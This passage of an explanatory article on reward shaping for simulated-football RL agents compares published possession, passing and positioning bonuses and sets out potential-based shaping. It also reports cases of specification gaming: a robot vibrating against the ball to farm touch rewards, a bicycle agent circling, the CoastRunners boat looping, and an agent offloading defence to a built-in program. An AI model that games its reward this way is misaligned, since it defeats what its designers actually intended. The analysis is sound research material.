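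Goal difference is a limited measure because it depends on the opponent. Kurach and colleagues trained one agent to beat the medium bot by about four goals, then trained a second agent against the first. The second agent beat the first by about twelve goals but was roughly level with the bot. The benchmark results therefore show only how the checkpoint reward affected play against three versions of one hand-written bot.

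Even against that opponent, the goal difference measures only the net effect of the bonus, which combines what an agent gains by learning faster with anything it loses by chasing checkpoints at the expense of goals. PPO's rise from 0.09 to 8.71 shows that the gain far outweighed any loss, but does not rule one out. A loss would be easier to detect with DQN, which learned well from goals alone and so had less to gain from the bonus. After 500 million steps, DQN did worse with the bonus against the easy bot, nearly the same against the medium bot and better against the hard bot, so its results show no consistent sign of harm.

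## Bonuses for possession, passing and positioning

The checkpoint reward depends only on how far up the pitch a team has had the ball. Other designers reward holding the ball, winning it back, passing it or standing in useful places. The influence of such a bonus depends on how often it is given as well as on its size. A team that collects a bonus of 0.0001 at all 3,000 steps of a match receives 0.3 in total, three times as much as from a single bonus of 0.1.

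### Four kinds of bonus

A once-per-episode bonus, such as the checkpoint reward or the bonus that Qin and colleagues used in RoboCup 2D, has a fixed maximum. Both are based on the assumption that attacks have to move forward, which is wrong when a team under pressure should pass back to its goalkeeper, or when it leads with a minute left. But the bonus can mislead an agent only while some of it remains to be collected.

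A per-step bonus rewards the team at every step while some condition holds, such as having the ball, so only the length of the match limits the total. A possession bonus reflects the fact that neither team is likely to score without the ball. The bonus stops being useful when the team is behind. A team that trails 0–1 with a minute left and passes the ball safely around its own defence collects the bonus at each of the 600 remaining steps but loses the match.

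A per-event bonus rewards each completed pass, tackle or similar action, so the total bonus has no fixed limit. Rewarding passes encourages agents to use their teammates and to move the ball by passing, which is faster than dribbling. But it also encourages a striker alone in front of an empty goal to pass instead of shooting, and it rewards two unmarked defenders for passing back and forth.

A matched bonus adds reward for a gain and subtracts the same amount for the opposite loss, for example +0.2 for winning the ball and −0.2 for losing it. Like a holding bonus, it is based on the belief that possession is valuable, but its gains and losses cancel over a match. However, it penalises giving the ball away even when that is the right choice. A defender who clears the ball upfield to stop a dangerous attack may lose the same 0.2 as one who dribbles into an opponent.

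### What published designs pay

*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adds four terms to the goal reward. A team receives 0.0001 for each step it holds the ball and 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal. It loses 0.001 when its players gather too closely and 0.001 when a player is outside the pitch. Every learning agent on the team gets the same reward. Because the system trains against copies of itself, the rewards are also zero-sum, meaning that one team loses whatever the other gains.

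The holding bonus can therefore add at most 0.3 to a team's total over a match, or subtract 0.3 if the opponents always have the ball. It nearly cancels out in an ordinary match. A team that has the ball for 60% of the steps, against 40% for its opponents, gains only 0.06.

The passing bonus is less clearly defined, because "before a goal" could mean that only passes leading to a goal count. TiZero averaged 1.3 assists a match, so rewarding only assists would add a trivial amount, about 0.07 a match. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, which reuses the design, gives 0.05 for any successful pass. At that rate, TiZero's 19.2 passes a match would be worth at most 0.96, almost as much as a goal, before subtracting the opponents' passes.

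The crowding penalty has the largest maximum. A team that stayed bunched together for a whole match would lose 3 points, the same as for conceding three goals. The 2025 paper makes the penalty gradual by deducting 0.00002 for each pair of teammates who are too close, which adds up to about 0.001 when the whole team clusters. Two defenders who stand side by side all match then lose their team only 0.06 points. This makes sense because some crowding is good football, for instance when defending a corner.

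*Diversity is Strength* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that won both the five-a-side and the eleven-a-side tracks of a 2022 football AI competition. Its main agent received ±1 for goals, ±2 for winning or losing the match, and ±0.2 for gaining or losing possession. The team kept this list short because they thought relying heavily on hand-made rewards could narrow the agent's strategies. Other agents, which served partly as varied opponents, could also receive 0.0003 per step for holding the ball, 0.1 for a successful slide tackle and 0.1 for a "secondary attack", a bonus meant to improve passing.

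The holding bonus here can reach 0.9 in a match, three times TiZero's, but the reward for the result makes it less dangerous than its size suggests. A team that is a goal down with a minute left can earn 0.18 by keeping the ball, while an equaliser is worth 3, with one point for the goal and two for avoiding the defeat. TiZero has no separate reward for the result, so the same minute of possession is worth 0.06 and an equaliser is worth 1.

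Song and colleagues list several other reward terms for training teams with different styles. One gives +1 for gaining possession and −1 for losing it, another gives +1 for a successful pass and −1 for a failed one, and a third gives +1 for an assist. A pressing term subtracts reward in proportion to a player's distance from the ball. Designers multiply each term by a weight before adding it to the goal reward. The paper's two worked examples use weights of 0.1 for pressing and 0.3 for assists. Song and colleagues also vary the goal reward by position. Forwards get only half the penalty for a conceded goal, and defenders get only half the reward for a scored one, which encourages forwards to take risks and defenders to avoid them.

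The table compares these terms over a 3,000-step match. It leaves out the zero-sum adjustment for the opponents' bonuses.

| Design | Term | Kind | Value | Possible total in a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurach and colleagues | Checkpoints | Once per episode | 0.1 for each of ten zones | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues | Holding the ball | Per step | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| | Passing | Per event | 0.05 | No fixed limit; about 1 for 20 passes |
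| | Crowding | Per step | −0.001 | −3 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2023 | Gaining or losing the ball | Matched | ±0.2 | Between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| | Holding the ball | Per step | 0.0003 | 0.9 |
| | Slide tackle | Per event | 0.1 | No fixed limit; 1 for 10 tackles |
| Song and colleagues | Gaining or losing the ball | Matched | ±1 before weighting | Between −1 and 1 before weighting |
| | Passing | Per event | ±1 before weighting | No fixed limit |
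| | Assist | Per event | 0.3 | 0.3 for each assisted goal |
| | Pressing | Per step | −0.1 × distance to the ball | About −150 at an average distance of 0.5 |

The pitch is two units long in the simulator's coordinates, so a player half a unit from the ball is a quarter of the pitch away. If the formula applies at every step exactly as printed, moving a tenth of a unit closer on average would be worth 30 points over a match, as much as 30 goals. The code may well scale the term down, but anyone copying the formula should check, because a per-step term without its scale factor can easily outweigh the reward for goals.

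### Why gains and losses have to cancel

If a team gets a bonus for winning the ball and no penalty for losing it, it can farm the bonus, collecting it repeatedly without getting any closer to winning the match. In the five-a-side experiments of *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* by Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), teams won the ball about 20 times a match. At 0.2 each time, such a bonus would give a team about 4 points a match from ordinary play, and the team could earn more by deliberately giving the ball away and winning it back.

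Subtracting 0.2 for each loss removes the profit, because every cycle of losing and regaining the ball then adds up to zero. Gains and losses alternate, so without discounting the total over a match depends only on who has the ball at the two ends:

total bonus = 0.2 × (possession at the end − possession at the start)

where possession is 1 if the team has the ball and 0 if it doesn't. The team can win the ball five times or fifty times and the answer is the same. The agent still gets useful feedback, since the +0.2 arrives at the moment of the tackle.

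Gains and losses cancel only if the code records every loss as well as every gain. If a ball that rolls out of play doesn't count as a loss, but the next touch counts as a gain, the team can build up reward by repeating the sequence. Adding a bonus for gains alone creates the same problem. With the 2023 values of Sun and colleagues, losing the ball subtracts 0.2, while winning it back with a slide tackle adds 0.2 for possession and 0.1 for the tackle. Each cycle would give the team a net gain of 0.1, although every slide tackle risks a foul.

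Making the two numbers equal and opposite is not enough either. The passing term in Song and colleagues' list looks matched, but a failed pass doesn't undo a successful one, and a team can complete any number of passes in a row. TiZero's passes succeeded 73% of the time. At that rate, the average pass would earn 0.46 before weighting, and 20 attempts would earn about 9 points. Any team that completes more than half its passes would earn more reward by passing more, wherever the passes went.

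Even when the code is correct, discounting gives the agent a small incentive to delay losing the ball, because a later penalty counts for less. *Diversity is Strength* uses a discount factor of 0.9995, so delaying a 0.2 penalty by one step is worth 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. TiZero's reward for holding the ball for one step is exactly the same. Matching a possession bonus with an equal penalty stops the agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly losing and regaining the ball, but it still leaves a small reward for holding it.

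In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) trained agents at the games company Electronic Arts in a simplified team-sports simulator with one player on each side. With a goal-only reward, an agent trained with DQN scored 22% of the goals against a hand-written opponent. With an added reward of 0.8 for gaining the ball and an equal penalty for losing it, the agent scored 80%, and its share of possession rose from 36% to 65%. But an agent trained using PPO with the same bonus and opponent settled on keeping the ball in its own half.

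The two-a-side version of the experiment suggests that it also matters who receives the bonus. Zhao and colleagues trained one agent alongside a hand-written teammate. When the agent received ±0.8 whenever either player gained or lost the ball, it learned nothing useful and its team lost. When it received the bonus only for its own gains and losses, it scored 54% of all goals and the teammate another 20%. A likely reason is that the team bonus rewarded the agent for things the teammate had done. But with the individual bonus, the teammate had the ball just 18% of the time, less than either opponent. An individual bonus of this kind punishes passing if the code counts a pass to a teammate as losing the ball.

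### Scoring the whole state of play

Possession and passing are crude signs of good play, since the ball is worth more on the penalty spot than by the corner flag. Expected possession value estimates how likely a possession is to produce a goal, given where the ball is and what is happening in the match. *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning* (Gu, De Silva and colleagues, 2023) extends this to the positions of all the players. For each point on the pitch, it multiplies the probability that the attackers would control the ball there by the value of having it there, and adds up the results. The total measures how dangerous the attack is, and the defending agents received feedback based on it at every step.

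Gu and colleagues tested the bonus only in defence. Four learning agents and a stationary goalkeeper faced six scripted attackers, and each episode ended when the attackers scored, the ball went out or either side committed a foul. They trained five teams per method, each for two million steps. Against the hardest attackers, the average goal difference was −0.15 with the bonus and −0.40 without it, so the defenders conceded in roughly 15% of attacks instead of 40%. The figures were −0.12 and −0.23 against the medium attackers, and −0.07 and −0.12 against the easy ones.

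The replays suggest why. Without the bonus, all four defenders ran at the player with the ball, and an attacker behind them received a pass with nobody in the way. With the bonus, the defenders didn't rush straight at the opponent.

One weakness of the test is that a foul ends the episode. If the bonus deducts reward from the defenders for danger at every step, they can stop the deductions by fouling. Goal difference won't reveal this because the attackers never get to take the free kick. Gu and colleagues don't describe their agents doing this, but a full match would be a better test. In the full matches that Ma and colleagues studied, a bonus based on the ball's position alone did not raise win rates above those from goal-only training.

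The timing of the reward matters as much as the quality of the estimate. A team rewarded at every step for the value of its position can accumulate reward by staying in a good position without shooting. *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* describes a 2023 design that avoids this by giving the reward only at the end of each possession. An agent that learns by playing could still accumulate reward through many short possessions, unless it were also penalized for losing the ball.

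Rewarding the change in value solves both problems. *Maximising the Set-Piece Return* (2026) uses this approach to arrange attackers at a corner kick. The agent adjusts the attackers' positions and speeds, and its reward at each step is the change in the layout's estimated value. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the value of the final layout minus that of the first, so moving a player away and back gains nothing. The estimate is the weak point, because the method keeps the defenders frozen while it moves the attackers, and real defenders would follow them.

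*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) applies a similar idea to the ball. Its team reward is positive when the ball moves towards the opponent's goal and negative when it moves away, in proportion to the ball's speed. If the ball goes forward and returns to where it started, the rewards nearly cancel. Each player also gets a small reward for moving towards the ball and a penalty for moving away from it. These don't cancel as closely, because the ball moves too. A player who repeatedly kicks the ball ahead and runs after it earns the reward on every chase, but isn't penalised when the kick increases the distance again.

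### Using bonuses to choose a playing style

Bonuses can change how agents end up playing as well as how fast they learn, and several teams of researchers use them for this reason. One of the additional agents in *Diversity is Strength* received the holding bonus so that it would play more cautiously. Sun and colleagues then had four of their agents play 100 matches each against the same opponent. The agent with the holding bonus kept the ball longest and passed least, while the main agent scored the most goals. The holding bonus doesn't depend on how a team keeps the ball, and this agent learned to do so by dribbling rather than passing.

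In five-a-side matches, Song and colleagues' pressing term produced a different style, in which all four outfield players chase the ball together. TiZero's crowding penalty discourages this behaviour, so two groups working in the same simulator encouraged opposite styles of play.

The best measurements come from the 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who trained one policy to play in many styles. Before each training match, their program chose settings for ten aspects of play: winning, scoring, not conceding, holding the ball, gaining possession, passing, spacing, formation, type of shot and type of movement. The settings changed the rewards and were also an input to the policy, so it learned to play differently for different settings. Sun and colleagues list the range of each setting but not the reward it changes, so readers cannot calculate the maximum reward per match from the list.

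They then changed one setting at a time from 0 to 1, kept the others fixed, and played 1,000 matches at each value. The table shows the averages for five of the settings, with the result at 0 first.

| Setting | Win rate | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Share of time with the ball | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the ball | 48% → 47% | 2.79 → 2.02 | 1.99 → 1.06 | 25% → 34% | 147 → 124 |
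| Gaining possession | 46% → 49% | 2.54 → 2.66 | 1.82 → 1.18 | 25% → 32% | 128 → 138 |
| Passing | 50% → 47% | 2.56 → 2.39 | 1.49 → 1.41 | 29% → 28% | 131 → 150 |
| Spacing (compact to wide) | 50% → 33% | 2.48 → 2.62 | 1.49 → 3.89 | 29% → 24% | 163 → 118 |
| Formation (deep to advanced) | 28% → 31% | 1.26 → 2.90 | 1.14 → 8.51 | 30% → 23% | 115 → 116 |

Raising the setting for holding the ball made the team score 0.77 fewer goals on average and concede 0.93 fewer, but hardly changed its win rate. Over 1,000 matches, these changes in goals are far too large to be chance, but a difference of one to three percentage points in the win rate could easily be. A designer who looked only at win rates would conclude that the bonus made no difference, although it had changed how the team played. The averages also don't separate matches by score, so they can't show whether the cautious style hurts a team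 that is behind.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two separately trained agents, because one of those may simply have learned less. Here the same network plays both ways, so a failure to learn to attack doesn't explain the cautious play. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a designer removed a bonus partway through training, because the settings stayed part of the reward throughout.

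The positioning settings reduced performance the most. They are targets rather than strengths, so 0 means a compact or deep team, not the absence of a bonus. Teams at either extreme of formation won only about 30% of matches, while teams with most other settings, and formation in the middle of its range, won about half. A deep team scored little, and an advanced one conceded more than eight goals a match. Spacing also affected passing more than the passing setting did, because players who stand close together find it easier to pass. A designer who wants more passes might therefore do better to adjust the team's shape, though the right shape depends on the opponent. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), a measure of good positioning rose during training although the reward did not directly encourage it, so positioning doesn't always need a bonus.

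Sometimes the style of play is part of the objective. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) describes a video game goalkeeper whose developers designed its reward with a professional goalkeeper. The agent receives a reward for saves, a bonus for staying near the middle line, and penalties for unnecessary movement. Because the simulated goalkeeper never tires, without these terms it could move constantly and save more shots than a human could. The developers accept the risk of conceding a few more goals because they want it to move like a person. The same bonus would be a mistake if the only objective were to prevent goals.

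## How a bonus can lead to unwanted play

Sun and colleagues deliberately used a holding bonus to produce cautious play, but a similar bonus can also produce cautious play that nobody wanted. Sometimes the unwanted play earns the most reward, so even a perfect learner would adopt it. In other cases, better play would earn far more, but the agent never discovers it. Longer training may help an agent that hasn't found the better play, but if the unwanted play earns the most reward, more training only makes the agent better at it.

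### Collecting the same bonus again and again

In the best-known story about a football bonus, a robot was rewarded for touching the ball. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe how the robot "vibrates", touching the ball continually and never trying to score, because the touches add up to more reward than a goal.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this behaviour as switching back and forth between touching and not touching the ball, which explains the vibration. If the reward is for making contact, a robot that rests its foot on the ball earns it only once. To earn it again, the robot has to break contact and retouch the ball, and it earns more by doing this faster.

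Suppose each touch earns 0.1 and a goal earns 1, with ten steps a second and a discount factor γ of 0.993. A robot that touches the ball once a second from now on has a discounted return of about 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would earn by scoring immediately. With two touches a second, the return is about 2.9.

The story is hard to trace. Writers usually credit the robot to David Andre and Astro Teller and cite *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which proved which bonuses are safe from this problem. That paper attributes some "well-known 'bugs'" in shaping to bonuses that lack the form it proved safe. But *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) doesn't mention a robot that vibrated or stayed beside the ball. It describes a simulated team for the 1998 RoboCup competition, which Andre and Teller developed by genetic programming,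 repeatedly altering and recombining the best programs in a population. Kicking the ball earned credit, but so little that a single goal outweighed it.

If the vibrating robot was theirs, they left that work out of this paper. Parr names no source for the story, and *Reinforcement Learning* says only that an agent "might" learn to behave this way, so the story is best treated as an anecdote, although the arithmetic behind it is sound.

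The same arithmetic gives a simple test for a bonus that a team collects at every step, such as a reward for holding the ball. If the bonus is b per step and the team collects it forever, its discounted value is

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

A goal scored immediately is worth 1, so holding the ball forever is worth more if the per-step bonus b is greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Kurach and colleagues used γ = 0.993 for IMPALA, which gives a break-even bonus of 0.007 per step, and γ = 0.999 for DQN, which lowers it to 0.001. A bonus of 0.002 would therefore make holding the ball forever worth more than an immediate goal for DQN, but not for IMPALA.

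The test assumes that a goal puts an end to the bonuses. In a full match, the opponents kick off after a goal, and the team that scored can win the ball back and start holding it again. If that takes k steps, scoring costs the team only k steps of bonuses, and holding is worth more if

b × (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ) > 1

With γ = 0.993 and a wait of ten seconds (k = 100), the break-even bonus rises to about 0.014. Uncertain shots lower it. A shot with a 10% chance of scoring has an expected reward of 0.1 instead of 1, so if the team also loses the ball for ten seconds after a miss, the break-even bonus falls to about 0.0014.

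In 2023, Sun and colleagues gave some agents a holding bonus of 0.0003 per step. This is far below 0.007, but with their discount factor of 0.9995, the simple break-even is only 0.0005. A team that never lost the ball over a 3,000-step match would collect a discounted total of about 0.47, so the bonus alone could not make it turn down a certain goal. It could make the team turn down a poor shot, because ten seconds of possession is worth about 0.03, the same as a 3% chance of scoring.

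Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a much milder effect than the one in the story of the vibrating robot. Teams with a stronger reward for holding the ball scored fewer goals, but they still attacked and won about as often.

### Rewarding progress without charging for retreat

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their account that the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

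Klassen's lecture slides reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last one. Each move between positions earns a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 for each forward move between positions, so a forward move earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1. One step forward and one step back therefore earn 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever eventually collects more than it would by going to the goal.

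Discounting can fix this example if γ is low enough. At γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 103, while moving back and forth from the first position is worth about 51. At γ = 0.999, going to the goal is worth about 106, but moving back and forth is worth about 501.

A high discount factor makes the checkpoint reward, which is limited, less misleading, because late goals keep more of their value. But if the agent can collect a bonus forever, a high discount factor strengthens the incentive to keep collecting it, because later bonuses also keep more of their value.

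The checkpoint reward would have this problem if it were not limited to one bonus per zone. A team that collected 0.1 every two seconds for a whole match would earn a discounted total of about 0.8 at γ = 0.993, less than the reward for one immediate goal, but about 4.8 at γ = 0.999.

A similar loop appeared in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race as quickly as possible, and it received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the boat went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Like the football checkpoints, the blocks were meant to mark progress towards the real goal, but the boat could earn the reward for a block more than once.

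Krakovna and colleagues say that the shaping reward had changed which policy was best, so the boat had correctly learned the task the reward defined. They add that a very good algorithm may exploit a flawed reward in an intricate way that a weaker algorithm would miss. A football bonus that causes no trouble with one training algorithm may therefore cause trouble with a better one.

Parr's slides give a different version of the bicycle story, in which the agent gets a bonus for balancing and rides in circles because turning towards the goal might make it fall. That would be a different flaw, which a penalty for riding away from the goal would not fix. Since a story with a published original can change this much in retelling, the details of the vibrating robot story may also be unreliable.

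Agents learned such loops in the bicycle and boat examples, but neither example comes from football. The reward rules for some football bonuses, such as the one for running towards the ball, appear to have the same weakness, but this is only a prediction from the rules.

### When a limited bonus changes a decision

Limiting the total bonus stops an agent from collecting it endlessly, but the bonus can still change individual decisions. Suppose an attacker in a practice scenario has collected the bonuses for five of the ten checkpoint zones. It can shoot now, with a 30% chance of scoring, or dribble through the other five zones and then shoot from a worse position, with a 10% chance. The episode ends when it scores or loses the ball.

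If the attacker shoots now, it has a 30% chance of scoring, which would earn it 1 for the goal and 0.5 for the uncollected zones. A miss earns nothing more, so the expected reward is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. If it dribbles, it is sure of the 0.5 and then has a 10% chance of earning another 1, for an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The checkpoint reward therefore favours dribbling, although the attacker will score only a third as often.

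The reward for uncollected zones doesn't prevent this, because the attacker receives it only if the shot goes in. An attacker that shoots early and misses gets no bonus for the remaining zones, while one that dribbles through them first keeps those bonuses even if it then misses.

Dribbling would be the better choice here even if the attacker could never score afterwards, because 0.5 is more than 0.45. In general, if the uncollected bonuses add up to m, collecting them is worth more than shooting when the shot's chance of scoring is below m / (1 + m). This threshold is about 33% with five zones left and about 9% with one left.

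The example so far assumes that the dribble always succeeds. If the attacker can lose the ball, shooting is better once the chance of getting through each zone falls below about 91%. The bonus is most misleading when the attacker can advance safely into positions that are hard to score from, such as the area beside the goal.

In a full match, attackers who shoot early and miss can still collect the remaining zones later. The table compares shooting early with dribbling through the remaining zones first. It assumes that the dribble takes one second per zone, that the later shot comes one second after the last zone, and that a team that misses its early shot collects the remaining zones a minute later. It ignores all other future rewards.

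| Reward and setting | Shoot now | Dribble, then shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Goals only, no discounting | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Checkpoints, practice scenario, no discounting | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Checkpoints, practice scenario, γ = 0.993 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Checkpoints, full match, no discounting | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Checkpoints, full match, γ = 0.993 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Checkpoints, full match, γ = 0.999 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

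Without discounting, shooting is clearly better in a full match, because a miss only delays the bonuses. At γ = 0.993, bonuses a minute away are worth almost nothing, so the choice is nearly the same as in the practice scenario. At γ = 0.999, those bonuses keep about half their value, and shooting is better again.

The probabilities in this example are invented, and there is no documented case of an agent that turned down good shots to collect checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, whose QMIX agents never scored past a single opponent unless a filter forced them to shoot when they had a good chance. Those agents may have preferred the position bonus to shooting, or they may never have learned to shoot. A better test would compare how good a scoring chance agents need before they shoot when trained with and without the bonus.

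### Getting stuck on an easy reward

The best-documented failure of shaping in football comes from a 51 cm tall humanoid robot that learned to play one-a-side matches. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues first trained two separate skills in simulation: getting up from the ground, and scoring against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately. They then used both skills to guide training for the full game. To test whether this preparation mattered, they also trained agents without it.

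When those agents received rewards only for goals scored and conceded, they never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. Other agents, which received the full set of bonuses and a penalty for being on the ground, learned to get up but then stood still. They never walked or scored, even though they could have earned bonuses for moving forward and for moving towards the ball.

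Standing still was nevertheless far from the best policy, even under the shaped reward. The robot earned at most 0.02 per step for staying upright. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Haarnoja and colleagues used, standing upright forever was worth at most 2. An immediate goal was worth 1,000. The robot acted 40 times a second, so a goal ten seconds away was 400 steps away and still worth about 18. By the break-even test, the reward for standing would have had to exceed 10 per step to be worth more than an immediate goal.

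The agents were therefore stuck, and a rough calculation suggests why. An agent lost 0.5 reward per step while lying on the ground, so it lost about 17, after discounting, in a one-second fall. It gained only about 0.08 per step by walking towards the ball at half a metre per second, assuming the reward measured speed in metres per second. An agent that had not yet discovered goals would lose more reward than it gained by trying to walk if it fell more than about once every five or six seconds, and a beginner probably falls more often than that. Haarnoja and colleagues give the more general explanation that learning to get up and to play football at the same time was too hard an exploration problem.

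They also removed individual bonuses from their full method. Without the bonus for moving forward, the agents never learned the scoring skill. Without the bonus for moving towards the ball, they learned it more slowly but eventually performed slightly better. This is rare evidence from football that a bonus can speed up early learning but slightly reduce final performance. However, removing the same bonus from the full one-a-side game made the agents slightly worse, so this drawback may depend on the task.

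It isn't always possible to tell whether an agent is stuck. Zhao and colleagues' PPO agent, which had a bonus of 0.8 for gaining possession and an equal penalty for losing it, settled on keeping the ball in its own half. It may have failed to discover how to attack, or keeping the ball may have earned more reward, because a failed attack brought an immediate penalty of 0.8 that the agent could recover only by winning the ball again. Training several agents for longer, or starting some from a policy that already attacks, would help to separate the two explanations. If an agent that starts out attacking switches to holding the ball, the reward probably favours holding.

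### Effects on teamwork

Bonuses can also affect how players work together. In *robots play winning soccer*, an article about UT Austin's robot football team, Peter Stone predicts "a big pile of robots trying to get the ball" if each robot only tries to score. An individual bonus for winning the ball could have the same effect.

Suppose four teammates each receive a reward of 1 when their team scores, plus a personal bonus of 0.1 for winning the ball. Each player can chase the ball or stay in position. Every player who chases lowers the team's chance of scoring by two percentage points, which lowers each player's expected reward by 0.02. If all four chase, each has a one-in-four chance of winning the ball, for an expected bonus of 0.025, and the chance is higher with fewer chasers. Every player therefore earns more by chasing, whatever the others do. But when all four chase, each gains an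 expected 0.025 in bonuses and loses 0.08 in expected reward from goals.

If all the players share the bonus, this conflict disappears, because it no longer matters which of them wins the ball. However, a player who does nothing then receives the same reward as the others, which makes the value of helping harder to learn. Helping is still the better choice for a player who can do so, because it raises that player's own reward along with the team's. Idleness becomes the better choice only if effort reduces a player's reward, for instance when a designer adds a personal penalty for movement that is larger than the player's contribution to the team reward.

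No published study seems to have measured a football bonus that unintentionally made players crowd together or stop contributing. Song and colleagues' pressing term did make all four outfield players chase the ball, but it was meant to produce a pressing style. Gu and colleagues found that a bonus based on the whole state of play reduced crowding among their defenders, who all ran at the ball when trained on goals alone.

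In full matches with the checkpoint reward, the teams that Song and colleagues trained usually attacked through one key player, who found a gap in the defence and shot while teammates distracted the defenders. Perhaps the shared bonus let the others rely on that player. But this style may also have worked well against a bot with fixed weaknesses, and the same teams did cooperate in defence, moving forward together to catch attackers offside. The effect of the bonus is unclear without a comparison group trained only on goals. Song and colleagues wanted more passing, and they attribute the narrow style to training against a fixed opponent.

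In preliminary two-a-side experiments, Haarnoja and colleagues saw a simple division of labour in which a robot did not approach the ball when a teammate was closer to it. Their one-a-side reward included a personal bonus for moving towards the ball. If they kept that bonus in the two-a-side version, it was not enough to cause crowding, which is plausible because it was tiny compared with the reward for a goal. However, the robots were less agile than in the one-a-side game.

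Andre and Teller had noticed much earlier that their evolved players did not position themselves as human teams do. A player might settle on the left side of the pitch even if a teammate was already there. Andre and Teller left open whether this was a weakness of the method or of human ideas about football. Their scoring system gave each player some credit for getting near the ball, but they did not test whether that credit affected positioning.

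In Zhao and colleagues' two-a-side experiment, the agent with a personal bonus may have learned to keep the ball to itself, since its teammate rarely had it, but the team bonus worked even worse.

### An exploit that needed no bonus

The clearest exploit in Google Research Football came from a player-switching action that Kurach and colleagues tried and then removed, not from reward shaping. The action let agents leave the defending to the built-in program.

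The exploit was possible because the agent controlled only one player at a time. The program controlled the others and could make them run towards the ball when the opponents had it. The agent had to control the player with the ball in attack, so it could switch players only in defence. Switching away from a defender gave control of that player to the program, which already defended in roughly the right way. This was probably an improvement if the agent defended badly.

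Removing bonuses would not have removed the incentive to switch, because better defending means fewer goals conceded, which could increase the agent's reward even when only goals counted. The switch may even have improved the team's results, so it differs from a bonus that leads a team to pass up good shots. It was a problem because the researchers wanted to find out whether the agent could learn to defend by itself, so they removed the action.

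Krakovna and colleagues explain why people can disagree about such cases. Finding a loophole is a sign of strength to researchers who only want to know how well an algorithm maximises a given reward, but it is a problem for designers who want the agent to do the task as they intended.

A similar option later returned to the simulator. Song and colleagues describe two alternative official action sets that include a "built-in" action, which lets the program decide what a player does. They advise against both sets because they want agents to learn these decisions themselves. TiKick, a 2021 system whose makers claimed to be the first to tackle the full eleven-a-side game, let its agents use such an action. Its match results therefore reflect both what the agents learned and what the built-in program could already do, and goal difference alone can't separate the two.

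## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus can guide an agent without changing which policy is best, as long as it has a particular mathematical form. The designer scores every state by how promising it looks, and the agent receives the change in score at each step. It gains reward when play moves to a more promising state and loses that reward if play moves back. The checkpoint reward almost has this form, which makes it possible to calculate how many goals it can lead the agent to give up.

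### The theorem and its proof

A potential function, Φ, assigns a number to each state. It might be 0.1 when the team has the ball on the halfway line and 0.9 when it has the ball on the penalty spot. A bonus is potential-based if a move from state s to state s′ earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent uses for its return. The theorem is that adding such a bonus leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it, and vice versa. This is true even if Φ is a terrible guide to football.

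The proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, starts from the Bellman equation. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here E means the average over the possible next states s′, and max picks the best next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

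Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R − Φ(s) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again, which changes nothing. The subtracted copy can go inside the max, because it is the same for every next action:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the bonus F. If Q̂ stands for Q\* − Φ, the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

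This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus added. It has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the true action values in the shaped task. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). For example, if shooting is worth 0.3 and passing 0.2 in the original task, and Φ(s) is 0.5, they are worth −0.2 and −0.3 in the shaped task, and shooting is still better by 0.1.

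The argument requires γ to be below 1 and the potential to be bounded. If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward. Klassen adds that the same subtraction works for any policy, not just the best one, so a policy nearly optimal with the bonus is also nearly optimal without it.

### Carrying the ball forward and back

Suppose the potential is 0.3 in one zone and 0.4 in the next. Without discounting, a player earns 0.1 for carrying the ball forward and loses 0.1 for carrying it back.

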